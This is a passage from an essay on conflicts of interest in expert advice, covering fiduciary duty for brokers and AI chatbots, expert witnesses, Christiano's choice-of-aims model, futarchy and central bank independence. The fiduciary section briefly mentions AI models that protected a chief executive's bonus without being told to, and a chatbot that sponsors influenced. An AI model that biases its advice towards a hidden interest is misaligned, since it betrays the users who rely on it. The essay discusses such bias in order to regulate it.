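The law can also leave the interest in place but forbid advisers to act on it. A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, explains that this duty applies when one person has to rely on another who could take advantage of her, as clients rely on lawyers and patients on doctors. Loyalty means that the adviser may not benefit himself at the client's expense without her consent, and she can sue him if he does.

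American sales of annuities provide some of the best evidence on whether it helps to make advisers fiduciaries, who are legally required to act in their clients' interests. A saver who buys an annuity gives money to an insurance company, which pays her an income later. The economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that brokers earned commissions ranging from nothing to more than 10% of the saver's money, and earned more for selling worse annuities. In 2016, the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of annuities with high charges then fell by 52%, partly because insurers began to offer more cheap ones.

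Brokers owed a fiduciary duty in some American states but not in others, so Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared annuity sales on either side of state borders. They found that the duty raised savers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Their analysis suggests that it did so mainly by improving the advice itself, rather than by raising costs until the worst advisers left the business. The gain is welcome but small, and a duty of loyalty would not prevent bad advice from advisers who sincerely believe in it, as the Canadian ones did.

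A federal appeals court struck down the Labor Department's rule in 2018. The department issued another in 2024, but two judges in Texas suspended it before it took effect, and the government dropped its appeal in November 2025. That left in place a 1975 test, under which advice generally has to be given regularly to count as fiduciary. A broker who gives a new client one-time advice to move her pension savings into an annuity is usually not a fiduciary under that test.

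The protection American savers get depends on who advises them and what that person sells. Registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has forbidden brokers to put their own interests ahead of the customer's when they recommend an investment, but it does not make them fiduciaries. State insurance rules cover most sales of annuities with a fixed return. Savers may not realise that these advisers owe them different duties.

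### Should AI assistants be fiduciaries?

Erickson wants to extend fiduciary duty to chatbots that present themselves as advisers. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty on the companies that develop them. He argues that people come to rely on an assistant over months of use, can't check how the company trains it, and have no say when the company changes it. The company also designs it to look as if it acts on the user's behalf. Lange concludes that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and that they can breach these duties without harming anyone.

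One objection to expecting loyalty from a chatbot is that it is only a tool. Erickson replies that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, gives advice, and that the duty of loyalty could fall on the company anyway. Another objection is that a loyal assistant might be paternalistic, for example by refusing to tell someone which vape to buy because vaping is bad for him. Erickson thinks it should usually warn him and then answer, but admits that the line is hard to draw. Part of the difficulty is that "best interests" can mean either what the client wants or what the adviser thinks is good for him, and only an assistant guided by what the client wants would be trustworthy.

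Lina Khan and David Pozen, two American legal scholars, raised a different objection to an earlier proposal covering social media companies. They argued that the directors of such a company already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from whatever harms its users. Lange also leaves open who would owe the duty when people run a model on their own computers.

Erickson would let a company meet the duty in some conflicts of interest by disclosing them. An assistant discussing small-business loans, for example, would have to mention that payday lenders had funded it. But in the Kindle experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label hardly reduced the chatbot's influence. A rule against sponsors influencing the answer would protect people better. It might also be easier to enforce than a surgeon's duty, because an inspector can read the chatbot's instructions, remove the sponsor and run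 the same conversation again. The duty is harder to apply to the models that protected a chief executive's bonus without being told to. A duty of loyalty would not require the company to do much about a bias it didn't know of, but a duty of care might require it to look for one.

### Advisers with nothing to sell

The hiker could separate advice from treatment by asking one doctor whether she needs an operation and having another perform it. Accounting firms did not keep auditing and consulting separate in the 1990s. By 2000, as Cain notes, many firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, so an auditor who upset a client risked losing its consulting business. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, though those companies still pay for the audit.

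Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Still, this is some of the strongest evidence for any safeguard, because the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

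The need for a knee operation is harder to measure than pollution, so an independent doctor might make a different mistake. Separating advice from treatment also means that the hiker has to pay for two appointments, and the first doctor may know less about the operation than the surgeon who performs it.

A second opinion is a cheaper form of separation, but people don't always use it well. Loewenstein and colleagues found that clients gave biased advice the right weight only when they heard both opinions at the same time, knew that one adviser had a conflict of interest, knew that the other had none, and the biased advice was clearly biased. Most of these conditions are missing when a patient sees her surgeon and then someone else two months later.

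It also matters whom the hiker asks. Sah cites surveys in which 79% of surgeons said they would choose surgery if they had early prostate cancer, while 92% of radiation specialists said they would choose radiation. A man who sees a second surgeon will therefore probably hear the first opinion again, from someone who sincerely believes it. The hiker would learn more from a doctor in another specialty, preferably one who treats bad knees but earns nothing from either operations or exercises.

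### Expert witnesses and citizen juries

In American and British trials, each side usually hires its own experts and questions the other's. This helps to expose selective emphasis, but it also gives each expert a side. Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same criminals' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the criminals as more dangerous. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the difference can't be due to lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them.

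A judge can instead appoint an expert who works for neither side, which is the usual practice in Germany and France. American federal judges may do so too, but only about a fifth of those surveyed in the early 1990s had ever tried it. In 1996, a judge in charge of thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists. Two years later, they reported that the evidence did not link the implants to diseases of the immune system, which contradicted experts hired by the women's lawyers.

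The danger of using a neutral expert is that nobody will catch his mistakes. Courts nearly always follow the expert they appointed, so if he relies on an outdated study, the error may decide the case. It seems best to appoint a neutral expert but let both sides question him, as American federal rules already allow. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has suggested another compromise, in which a go-between finds an expert and doesn't tell her which side is paying.

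*The Tullock Problem and the Shaman Problem*, by Kling, discusses proposals by the economists Sandra Peart and David Levy, who want to use something like a trial to make public policy. In their book *Escape from Democracy*, they suggest that randomly chosen citizens, rather than regulators with a stake in the matter, should make regulatory decisions after hearing experts argue for different answers. They also want economists to disclose their political leanings as well as who pays them.

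Disclosing political leanings has the same problem as disclosing a fee, because a juror wouldn't know how much to discount an expert's advice. It might even make things worse, because a political label would make it easier to judge experts by whose side they are on, as people did in Kahan's experiment. The jury is a better idea, since most jurors would gain nothing from the decision, but it doesn't directly address the interests of the experts who advise them.

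Kling, also an economist, thinks jurors would be at least as likely as politicians to believe an expert who promises an easy cure. This is his guess, but it fits Tetlock's finding that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be overconfident. A jury could judge such a promise much better if it could try a payroll tax cut in two regions and meet again a year later.

### Matching safeguards to errors

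The table sets each safeguard against lying, selective emphasis, self-deception and honest error.

| Safeguard | Deals best with | Does little about | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Any error caused by money that the adviser can turn down | Sincere errors, if he can't avoid the conflict | More exaggeration, and pressure on the client to agree |
| Ban on commissions | Lying and selective emphasis, and perhaps self-deception after some years | Honest error | People with small savings may go without advice |
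| Fiduciary duty | Lying and selective emphasis that a client could prove in court | Self-deception, and honest error unless the adviser was careless | Lawsuits and compliance costs |
| Adviser with nothing to sell | Lying, selective emphasis and self-deception | Honest error | A second fee, and sometimes less specialised knowledge |
| Second opinion from another specialty | Self-deception and honest error | Mistakes that both specialties make | Time, and confusion if the opinions differ |
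| Opposing expert witnesses | Selective emphasis | Facts that neither side wants to mention | Experts lean towards whoever hires them |
| Court-appointed expert | Bias towards the side that pays | The expert's own honest errors | Judges and juries may defer too much |
| Citizen jury | Self-interest among the people who decide | Honest but overconfident experts | Jurors' time, and the appeal of easy answers |

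## Can a democracy let citizens set the aims and experts find the means?

Even if every economist who advised the minister were trustworthy, the country would still have to decide who makes the final decision on the payroll tax. It could leave the whole question to the people who know most, or it could let citizens set the aims and have others work out the means. Under most proposals for splitting the question this way, citizens still face the difficulty of finding out whether the people they trusted with the means did the job.

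### Rule by the best qualified

*Guardianship*, or rule by a supposedly better-qualified minority, lets experts choose the ends as well as the means. According to Dahl, guardians would need moral knowledge of what the public good is, instrumental knowledge of how to achieve it, and virtue (the ability and the will to pursue it).

In the *Republic*, Plato tries to supply all three. Future rulers study mathematics from 20 to 30 and philosophical argument for another five years, then spend 15 years in lesser posts and start to rule at 50. To keep them honest, Plato forbids them to own land, houses, gold or silver, which goes much further than any ban on commissions. But a ruler with no money can still favour his friends or enjoy his power. He can also mistake what suits rulers for what suits everybody, and nobody in Plato's city can correct him.

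In *Democracy and its critics*, Dahl (1989) repeated the argument from his lecture on nuclear weapons that experts have no special claim to moral knowledge, and argued that they have no special claim to virtue either. Knowing about dioxin doesn't make a toxicologist less selfish. She is also a layperson about payroll taxes, so a small group of guardians would have to rely on advisers much as a parliament does. Trusting a doctor is different from being ruled by guardians, because a patient can choose her surgeon and refuse the operation, whereas guardians would rule permanently.

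Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, finds three arguments in Dahl: the people know moral truth as well as any elite does, an elite that the people don't control won't act on that truth, and only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three because governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

Some people would surely govern better than others, but somebody has to choose them. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* recounts how, in the *Gorgias*, Gorgias boasts that an orator can be more persuasive than an expert, and Socrates replies that this is true only before an ignorant audience. So if the public chose the guardians, it might well choose orators. If the guardians chose one another, the public would have to trust them to recognise virtue, including their own.

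The American philosopher David Estlund thinks guardianship would be unjustified even if everyone could see who was wisest, because knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone a right to rule. His reply to the would-be guardian, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Citizens can't each consent to every law the way a patient can consent to an operation, so Estlund asks instead whether a form of rule is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. He thinks people can reasonably suspect any group of supposed experts of a bias nobody has noticed yet. Competence still matters to him, since he thinks a democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than a coin toss would.

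### A commission that drafts and a bureau that investigates

Mill wanted experts to write the laws without having the power to pass them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he complained that members of a large assembly spoil bills by amending clauses without understanding how they fit together. He proposed a commission, no bigger than a cabinet, whose members the Crown would appoint for five years. In his terms, the commission would supply the intelligence in lawmaking and Parliament the will. Parliament could order the commission to draft a law on any subject and could then pass the draft, reject it or send it back, but it couldn't amend it.

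Whoever writes a take-it-or-leave-it offer has more power than this suggests, as the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose the payroll tax is 10%, most members of Parliament want 8%, and the commission wants 6%. If members care only about how close the rate is to 8%, they will accept 6.1% rather than stay at 10%, so the commission gets almost what it wants. If the tax were already 8.5%, the lowest rate they would accept would be 7.5%. The less members like the existing law, the further the commission's bill can be from what they want. Mill's Parliament could send the bill back with instructions, which helps if the members know what to ask for.

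In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed keeping experts further from decisions. Each department of the federal government would have an intelligence bureau that collected facts and took no part in making policy. The researchers would have secure funds, jobs for life and the right to see any document and question any official, and they could be dismissed only after a trial by professional colleagues. Lippmann thought an expert's influence depends on keeping apart from the people who decide and not caring what they decide. He intended the facts mainly for officials, since he didn't think ordinary citizens had time to study every question.

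Lippmann's bureaus would remove some of the worst conflicts of interest, because a researcher with a job for life gains little from a payroll tax cut. But the researchers would still have to choose which facts to collect. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey replied that experts cut off from the public become "a class with private interests and private knowledge". A bureau whose staff knew nobody who had given up looking for work might count the unemployed accurately but never think to count those people.

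Dewey wanted experts to discover and publish the facts, and he wanted better public debate so that people could judge what the facts meant for them. He and Lippmann were closer than popular accounts of their "debate" suggest, since both thought experts should investigate and somebody else should decide. But Dewey wanted the whole public to use what the experts found.

### Citizens choose the aims

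Under Thomas Christiano's *choice-of-aims model*, citizens choose the values their society will pursue and the trade-offs between them, while the rest of the state finds the means. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) says he wanted a role that would keep citizens in control and still leave them time for a job and a family. He gives them the aims because there is no public standard for identifying moral experts. A voter may know someone wiser than herself and take their advice, but if the state gave that person extra votes, it would favour some citizens' interests over others'.

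In the model that *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) describes, parties and civic groups put together packages of aims and voters choose among them, so voters wouldn't have to specify dozens of trade-offs between aims themselves. One party might promise to keep unemployment below 5% even if inflation rises to 4%, and another might promise the reverse. Legislators and their advisers would then decide whether to use interest rates, hiring subsidies or the payroll tax. Majorities couldn't choose aims that deny anyone basic democratic or liberal rights. Experts could also filter out aims that conflict with scientific findings, which gives them a little more say over ends than the model's name implies.

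Ivanković worries that whoever words the packages can change what people choose. The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found this effect in 1988, using almost the same trade-off that divides the builder and the saver. Of the people they asked, 64% preferred 5% unemployment with 17% inflation to 10% unemployment with 12% inflation. When the question expressed those unemployment rates as 95% and 90% *employment*, only 46% chose the first option. Someone who cares less about a point of inflation than a point of unemployment should choose the first option either way, so the wording changed which of the two seemed to matter more to the majority. Competing parties can reduce this effect by describing each other's packages differently, but that doesn't help a voter who hears only one party.

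### How would voters know?

In *Values-Only Voting?*, Brennan compares Christiano's citizens to the owner of a yacht, who tells the captain where to go and leaves the sailing to him. The owner may not know whether a better captain would have been faster, but he can see whether he is in Bermuda or Haiti. Voters often can't tell whether the party they elected did its job. Suppose they elect a Full Employment Party, and after four years unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in a terrible recession. Voters could tell which only if they had the social science that Christiano says they lack, or could pick out experts who knew. Brennan adds that people who get used to leaving the means to others might become even worse at judging them.

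A voter may learn almost nothing about a government's competence from four years of results. Suppose that over that time unemployment falls by half a point on average under a competent government and rises by half a point under an incompetent one. Luck also moves unemployment up or down, with a standard deviation of two points. If unemployment rises by one point, a voter who began by thinking competence and incompetence equally likely should now put the chance of incompetence at 56%.

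She can do better by comparing her country with similar ones nearby. Suppose unemployment in those countries, which went through the same world events, stayed level on average, and that luck affecting only her own country has a standard deviation of one point. Her 56% should then rise to 73%. The political scientists Mark Kayser and Michael Peress found in 2012 that voters make such comparisons, but others have disputed this. Voters don't always make them. The economist Justin Wolfers found that people in American oil-producing states tended to re-elect their governors when the price of oil rose, though governors don't control the world price.

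Some outcomes are much easier for voters to judge. Christiano points out that democracies tend to avoid famines and protect basic rights better than other governments do, and voters don't need a model of the economy to notice a famine. He also cites research suggesting that the power of majorities, more than other features of democracy, accounts for the protection of rights. This is good evidence that voters can punish disasters, but much weaker evidence that they can judge a payroll tax cut that lowers growth by a fifth of a percentage point.

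Christiano's more detailed reply is that voters needn't judge the results alone. He relies on four mechanisms:

- Solidarity: citizens can turn to experts who share their aims, such as economists who work for their party.
- Overlapping knowledge: people who understand part of what an expert knows can pass it on.
- Competition: rival parties and interest groups have reason to look for mistakes in one another's claims.
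- Sanctions: politicians and experts who rely on bad science can lose votes or their reputations.

Overlapping knowledge works through a chain of explanations, in an example Ivanković quotes from Christiano's earlier work. The economist explains the payroll tax to a policy analyst, who knows some economics. The analyst explains it to a politician or a well-informed journalist, who explains it to everyone else. If each explanation succeeds nine times in ten, the citizen ends up with the right idea about 73% of the time. She can improve on that by listening to more than one chain, provided they don't all start with the same economist.

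Christiano expects "alarm bells" to go off when a party relies on science that the relevant experts consider seriously deficient. Citizens don't need to understand the science to hear them. Like Anderson's criteria for judging scientists, this should work better for climate change, where the experts broadly agree, than for the payroll tax. The employers' federation can hire an economist to warn against leaving the tax alone, and a trade union can hire another to warn against cutting it, so the builder still has to decide which expert to believe.

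Christiano at first thought it was enough for the state to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not they knew it was doing so. Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, who had already questioned this division of labour, persuaded him otherwise. By 2019 he was calling the choice-of-aims model incomplete. Citizens also need *reasonable confidence* that the state is pursuing their aims, and a way to respond when they lose that confidence. They need this partly so that they can revise the aims. If the country gets inflation down to 2%, the saver may see what happened to the builder's street and decide that 3% would have been better.

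This confidence depends on information, and people don't have equal access to it. Affluent and educated citizens know more about politics, and Christiano cites evidence that politicians respond more to affluent citizens. He argues that one remedy is to give workers more say at work, through unions or a direct share in running their firms, because this would also improve their participation in politics. A builder who belongs to a union can learn about the payroll tax at a meeting he was already going to, from someone whose job is to look after members' interests.

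Union members seem to take cues of this kind. Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit found that when the American car workers' union reversed its opposition to a trade agreement with South Korea, its members' views on trade moved with it. Whether that helped the members depends on whether the union judged the agreement correctly and acted in their interests. A union is an interested adviser too, and its officials may care more about keeping their members than about the unemployed.

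### Betting on the means

The American economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, a form of government in which voters wouldn't have to work out whether a policy had succeeded. Under the version in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007), voters still elect representatives, who mainly define a measure of national welfare and oversee how agencies calculate it. Anyone can propose a policy, and it becomes law if betting markets clearly show that traders expect it to raise the measure.

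Hanson's reason for not putting experts in charge is close to Dewey's. In *Futarchy*, on his university page, he warns that they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. A market has no permanent members. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it, and people who are often wrong lose their money or give up.

Suppose the assembly has adopted a welfare index that runs from 0 to 1, and someone proposes a cut in the payroll tax. An exchange sells shares that will pay the index's value in dollars five years from now, so a reading of 0.60 pays 60 cents. It opens two markets in these shares, one where trades count only if the government cuts the tax and one where they count only if it doesn't. The exchange cancels all trades in the market whose condition isn't met and refunds the traders' money.

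| | Market for "tax cut" | Market for "no tax cut" |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the time of the decision | 62 cents | 58 cents |
| After the decision to cut the tax | Trades stand | The exchange returns everyone's money |
| Payment if the index later reads 0.66 | 66 cents | None |
| Result for someone who bought one share | Gains 4 cents | Breaks even |

A buyer in the first market gets her money back if the government doesn't cut the tax, so she only has to consider what the index would be if it does. The price therefore shows roughly what traders expect in that case. Since 62 is higher than 58, the cut becomes law.

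Hanson adds several precautions. He suggests, for example, charging \$100,000 to make a proposal, returning ten times that amount if it succeeds, and requiring a clear price difference in each of two consecutive weeks. Another market could veto a policy if traders expected it to lower the welfare measure that representatives will be using a year later. The delay gives representatives time to correct a definition that leaves something out.

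Futarchy partly answers Brennan, because it gives someone other than the voter a strong reason to work out what the tax cut will do. But prices don't include the traders' reasoning, and Hanson thinks news media could leave it out too if it upset their audiences' cherished illusions about politics. If citizens need reasonable confidence that the state is pursuing their aims, they would have to get it from the market's record over many decisions.

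The early evidence on forecasting was encouraging. Hanson reports that betting markets beat major opinion polls in 451 out of 596 comparisons in American presidential elections, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005) that the comparison with polls is a little misleading, since a poll measures opinion on the day and doesn't try to predict the result. These markets also only forecast events, while futarchy would use prices to make decisions, which gives people new reasons to interfere with them.

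### Could an interest group buy a law?

Suppose well-informed traders think the index would be 0.57 with the tax cut and 0.58 without it, so the cut should fail. The employers' federation, whose members would save \$500 million, buys "tax cut" shares until the price reaches 62 cents. Hanson answers that everyone else can make money by selling to the federation, and will keep selling until the price falls. He cites theory and laboratory experiments suggesting that manipulators don't make prices less accurate, and may make them more accurate by attracting better-informed traders.

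The refunds weaken that argument. If the sellers push the price below 58 cents, the government rejects the cut and the exchange cancels their trades, so they earn nothing for being right. The federation also gets its money back and can try again next month. If it succeeds, it will have overpaid by 5 cents a share, which is worthwhile unless it has to buy more than 10 billion shares.

An expert might even help the wrong policy pass. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's result that a fully informed trader with no stake in a policy can sometimes profit by causing a worse decision. An economist who is sure that a "tax cut" share will pay 57 cents could sell as the price falls from 62 to 59, and then stop. The cut becomes law even though it is the worse policy, and he profits because he sold the shares for more than they pay. If he kept selling until the price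 reached 57, he would make nothing. Competition helps, because a small trader who doesn't expect to affect the decision has no reason to stop at 59. But *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) also warns that decision markets can reward people for misreporting what they know.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains how a government could fix the incentives by making some decisions at random. For example, it could follow the prices 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time, and multiply the gains and losses on an unlikely choice by 20. Honest forecasts would then pay as well as they do in an ordinary prediction market. However, the government would choose the policy that traders thought was worse in one decision out of 20, which a city might accept for parking charges but no country should accept for nuclear weapons.

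Field evidence suggests prices don't always recover quickly from manipulation. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), researchers made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. The effects partly faded but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. A national tax would attract far more attention than most questions on Manifold, but a small change to the rules for fertiliser labels might not, even if it was worth millions to one company.

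### Does the policy cause the result?

Critics have also argued that these prices show correlation rather than causation. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares them to studies of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, partly because they are thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. In the same way, a price shows how the country tends to do when the government cuts the tax, which may differ from the effect of the cut.

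Suppose a tax cut always raises the index by 0.05, from 0.70 to 0.75 in good times and from 0.40 to 0.45 in a recession. Good times and recession are equally likely. Ministers, who see the signs before traders do, cut the tax in 80% of recessions and 20% of good times. A share is then worth 51 cents if they cut the tax and 64 cents if they don't. The cut helps in every case, but share prices make it look very harmful because a cut usually means a recession is coming.

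In 2007, Hanson gave two ways to avoid this. People with inside information could trade, so that prices reflected what they knew, or the decision could follow directly from the prices. In the second case, the government's choice can't reveal anything that traders don't already know. An advisory market, which ministers can ignore, is therefore more exposed to the problem than futarchy.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson replied to a more precise version of the criticism, which involved an experiment with two coins. People bet on whether each coin would land heads if flipped. Coin A had a 60% chance of heads. Coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser would reveal which kind coin B was a day before the markets closed, and then flip whichever coin had the higher price. Coin A was more likely to land heads,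 but people bid much more for coin B because they knew the organiser would flip it only if it turned out to be the kind that always lands heads.

Hanson agrees that such prices are badly biased, but says the bias appears only when new information arrives after the prices are set and before the decision is made. He would fix the time of each decision and set prices just before it. If the government might want to wait, he would add "decide later" as a third option. This seems to solve the problem with the coins. But a government gets new information all the time, and Hanson's example of a cautious rule needs two weeks of prices. An economy usually doesn't change enough in two weeks for this to matter much, but in a banking crisis it could.

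### Gaming the measure

The welfare measure has to include everything people want the state to pursue, and how to trade those aims off against each other. Hanson suggests starting with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and improving it bit by bit. Representatives could compare each new version with the old one on real or imaginary choices and keep the one whose mistakes were more tolerable.

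Small details of the formula would matter a great deal. One version adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes, so an extra \$2,000 a head counts about three times as much for a group that lives on \$10,000 a head as for an equally large group on \$100,000. Hanson would also guide interest rates with a formula that subtracts both unemployment and inflation from economic growth, so a percentage point of each counts equally. The builder and the saver would both object, but only if someone explained to them what the formula meant.

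Traders would support any policy that raised the measured number, whether or not it made people better off. Suppose a new law paid parents to look after their neighbours' children instead of their own. GDP would rise, since it counts paid childcare but not what parents do at home, and the children would be no better off. Hanson accepts that his system would magnify errors like this. He replies that anyone who guides policy by a crude measure has the same problem, and that businesses manage it when they reward their staff. But a business can change a bonus scheme when it sees employees exploiting it, whereas futarchy would offer everyone in the country a cash reward for finding exploits.

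People could also tamper with the figures. Hanson would have several agencies measure the same thing and use the middle result, and he would bar the markets from approving policies that substantially changed the measurement. He pointed out that a great deal already depends on GDP and that most rich countries keep corruption of the figures within tolerable limits. That is less reassuring than it was in 2007, because in August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published weak employment figures.

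In 2007, Hanson found hardly any cases of people doing damage to win a financial bet. The closest was an employee who sabotaged about a thousand of his company's computers after betting that its share price would fall, but the price didn't fall. Prediction markets have since become a large business, and *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings, threats to journalists and suspected insider trading on military operations. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) blames incentives to corrupt the information that settles the bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that such tampering can distort prices in the underlying market, so people who never placed a bet get worse information.

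A thermometer is much easier to tamper with than a national index, so these cases are a stronger warning about narrow measures than about broad ones. Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, says that markets can forecast well without real money. Removing the money would remove the gambler's reason to cheat, but the employers' federation would still have one, because it wants the tax cut and would willingly lose its bet to get it.

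Insiders are a harder case for Hanson, because he wants them to trade. Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, argues that insiders have an advantage over ordinary traders, contrary to what promoters claim. An insider's bets make the price more accurate if he only has information, but a minister who can also delay the payroll tax cut by six months may be betting on his own decision.

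### Futarchy in practice

No country has tried futarchy. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have estimated trends in the Middle East under different American policies. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003 after critics in Congress attacked the idea of betting on terrorism, so nobody found out whether it would work.

The main trials of futarchy have come from cryptocurrency. In a blog post, Ethereum (2014) discussed it as a way to run decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online organisations that hold money in common and follow rules written in software. Members own tradable tokens, and the welfare measure is usually the token's price. By October 2026, decision markets governed \$50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about \$2.3 million each, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. Galaxy is a crypto investment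 firm, so it has some reason to present these markets favourably.

Some people who study these markets doubt that they can run without supervision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer could raise the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value for the members, for example by promising to buy tokens himself if his proposal passes. The suggested defences include human reviewers, whom the members would have to trust to screen proposals. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a handful of people may also decide the values built into a particular market, even if the members approve that market in a routine vote.

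These trials can show whether traders forecast well and whether manipulators get caught, but not much about how a country would choose its aims, because nearly every token holder wants the price to rise and anyone who disagrees can sell. The builder and the saver would have to agree on an index before the first bet, and neither can easily leave if he loses the vote.

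## What happens where institutions already divide ends from means?

The builder and the saver may never agree on a welfare index, but Britain already uses a much simpler one, the inflation rate. The government tells the Bank of England to keep inflation at 2%, and the Bank decides what interest rate will achieve that. England's health service, the citizens' assemblies of Ireland and France, and the decision aids that some clinics give to patients also separate ends from means, though none of them follows the choice-of-aims model exactly.

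### Central banks

The usual way to describe the split at a central bank comes from Debelle and Fischer's 1994 paper *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*. A bank has *goal independence* if it can choose the aims of monetary policy, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has *instrument independence* if it can choose how to pursue its aims. Debelle and Fischer thought a bank should have instrument independence but not goal independence.

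Britain adopted this arrangement a few years later. A 1998 law requires the government to tell the Bank of England regularly what its target is, and the chancellor does so in a public letter (HM Treasury, *Monetary policy remit*, 2025). A committee of nine then votes on interest rates. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the governor must write to the chancellor explaining what the committee is doing about it. Bailey (2025) wrote one of these letters in December 2025, when inflation was 3.2%.

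A government could take the committee's advice and set interest rates itself. The main argument against this is that it would be tempted to break its own promises. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon set out the problem in 1983, and a simple version goes like this. Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation that people expect, and $u$ unemployment. The government wants to keep its loss $L$ as low as possible:

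$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi - 2)^2 + \lambda u, \qquad u = u_n - c\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much the government minds unemployment, $u_n$ is unemployment when inflation surprises nobody, and $c$ is how far a surprise reduces it. Whatever people expect, the government does best to choose

$$\pi = 2 + \lambda c$$

If $\lambda$ is 4 and $c$ is 0.5, the policymaker will choose 4% inflation, even though it promised 2%. Workers and firms soon learn to expect 4%, so it no longer surprises them. Unemployment then returns to $u_n$, while inflation stays two points higher than promised.

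So the government hands over the decision partly because it doesn't trust itself, not only because the Bank knows more. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. He would be an unusual kind of trustworthy adviser, useful because his ends differ from those of the people he serves. Debelle and Fischer objected that such a central banker would also do too little about recessions.

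The evidence mostly supports instrument independence. In 17 rich countries, Debelle and Fischer found lower inflation where the law required the central bank to pursue stable prices but left it free to set interest rates and to refuse to finance the government. The rules for appointing governors made little difference. The sample is small, and a public that hates inflation may be more likely to set up an independent bank. But Romelli (2025) studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms giving banks more legal independence made monetary policy more disciplined, and that larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, also found that independence affected inflation much more in the long run than in the short run.

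Experts who agree on the end can still disagree about the means. In November 2025, five members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted to keep the rate at 4% and four voted to cut it to 3.75% (*Bank Rate maintained at 4%*, 2025). They may have had different forecasts, or they may have disagreed about whether it would be worse to cut too early or too late. The second disagreement is about values, and the 2% inflation target doesn't settle it.

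The target also doesn't settle how fast to bring inflation down, or how much unemployment to accept on the way. The builder and the saver would answer differently, and the British government leaves most of the choice to the committee, though it asks for an explanation. Debelle and Fischer thought that a bank isolated from politics should not make this choice alone. They found that countries with more independent banks lost more output in recessions. Germany, whose central bank was famously independent, lost output worth about 3.6% of a year's GDP for each percentage point it cut from inflation in the early 1980s, compared with about 1.8% in the United States.

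Monetary policy also moves money between people. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Bank of England bought large amounts of government debt to support the economy, which raised the prices of shares and bonds. The Bank estimated in 2012 that this had added about £600 billion to households' wealth, and that the richest 5% of households held 40% of the assets that had risen in value. Later research at the Bank found that the policy also protected jobs and had little effect on overall measures of inequality. Parliament can use taxes to compensate the people who lose, which is a fair reason to leave distribution out of the Bank's target, but Parliament doesn't have to compensate them.

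### The fight over the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has more freedom to choose its goals. In 1977, Congress told it to pursue maximum employment and stable prices without putting a number on either, and in 2012 the Fed chose its own 2% inflation target.

President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates. In August 2025, he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this protection by five votes to four and ruled that Cook should have had notice and a hearing. In another case that day, it struck down similar protections at a different agency. The Court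 did not decide what counts as cause, or whether Trump has cause to remove Cook.

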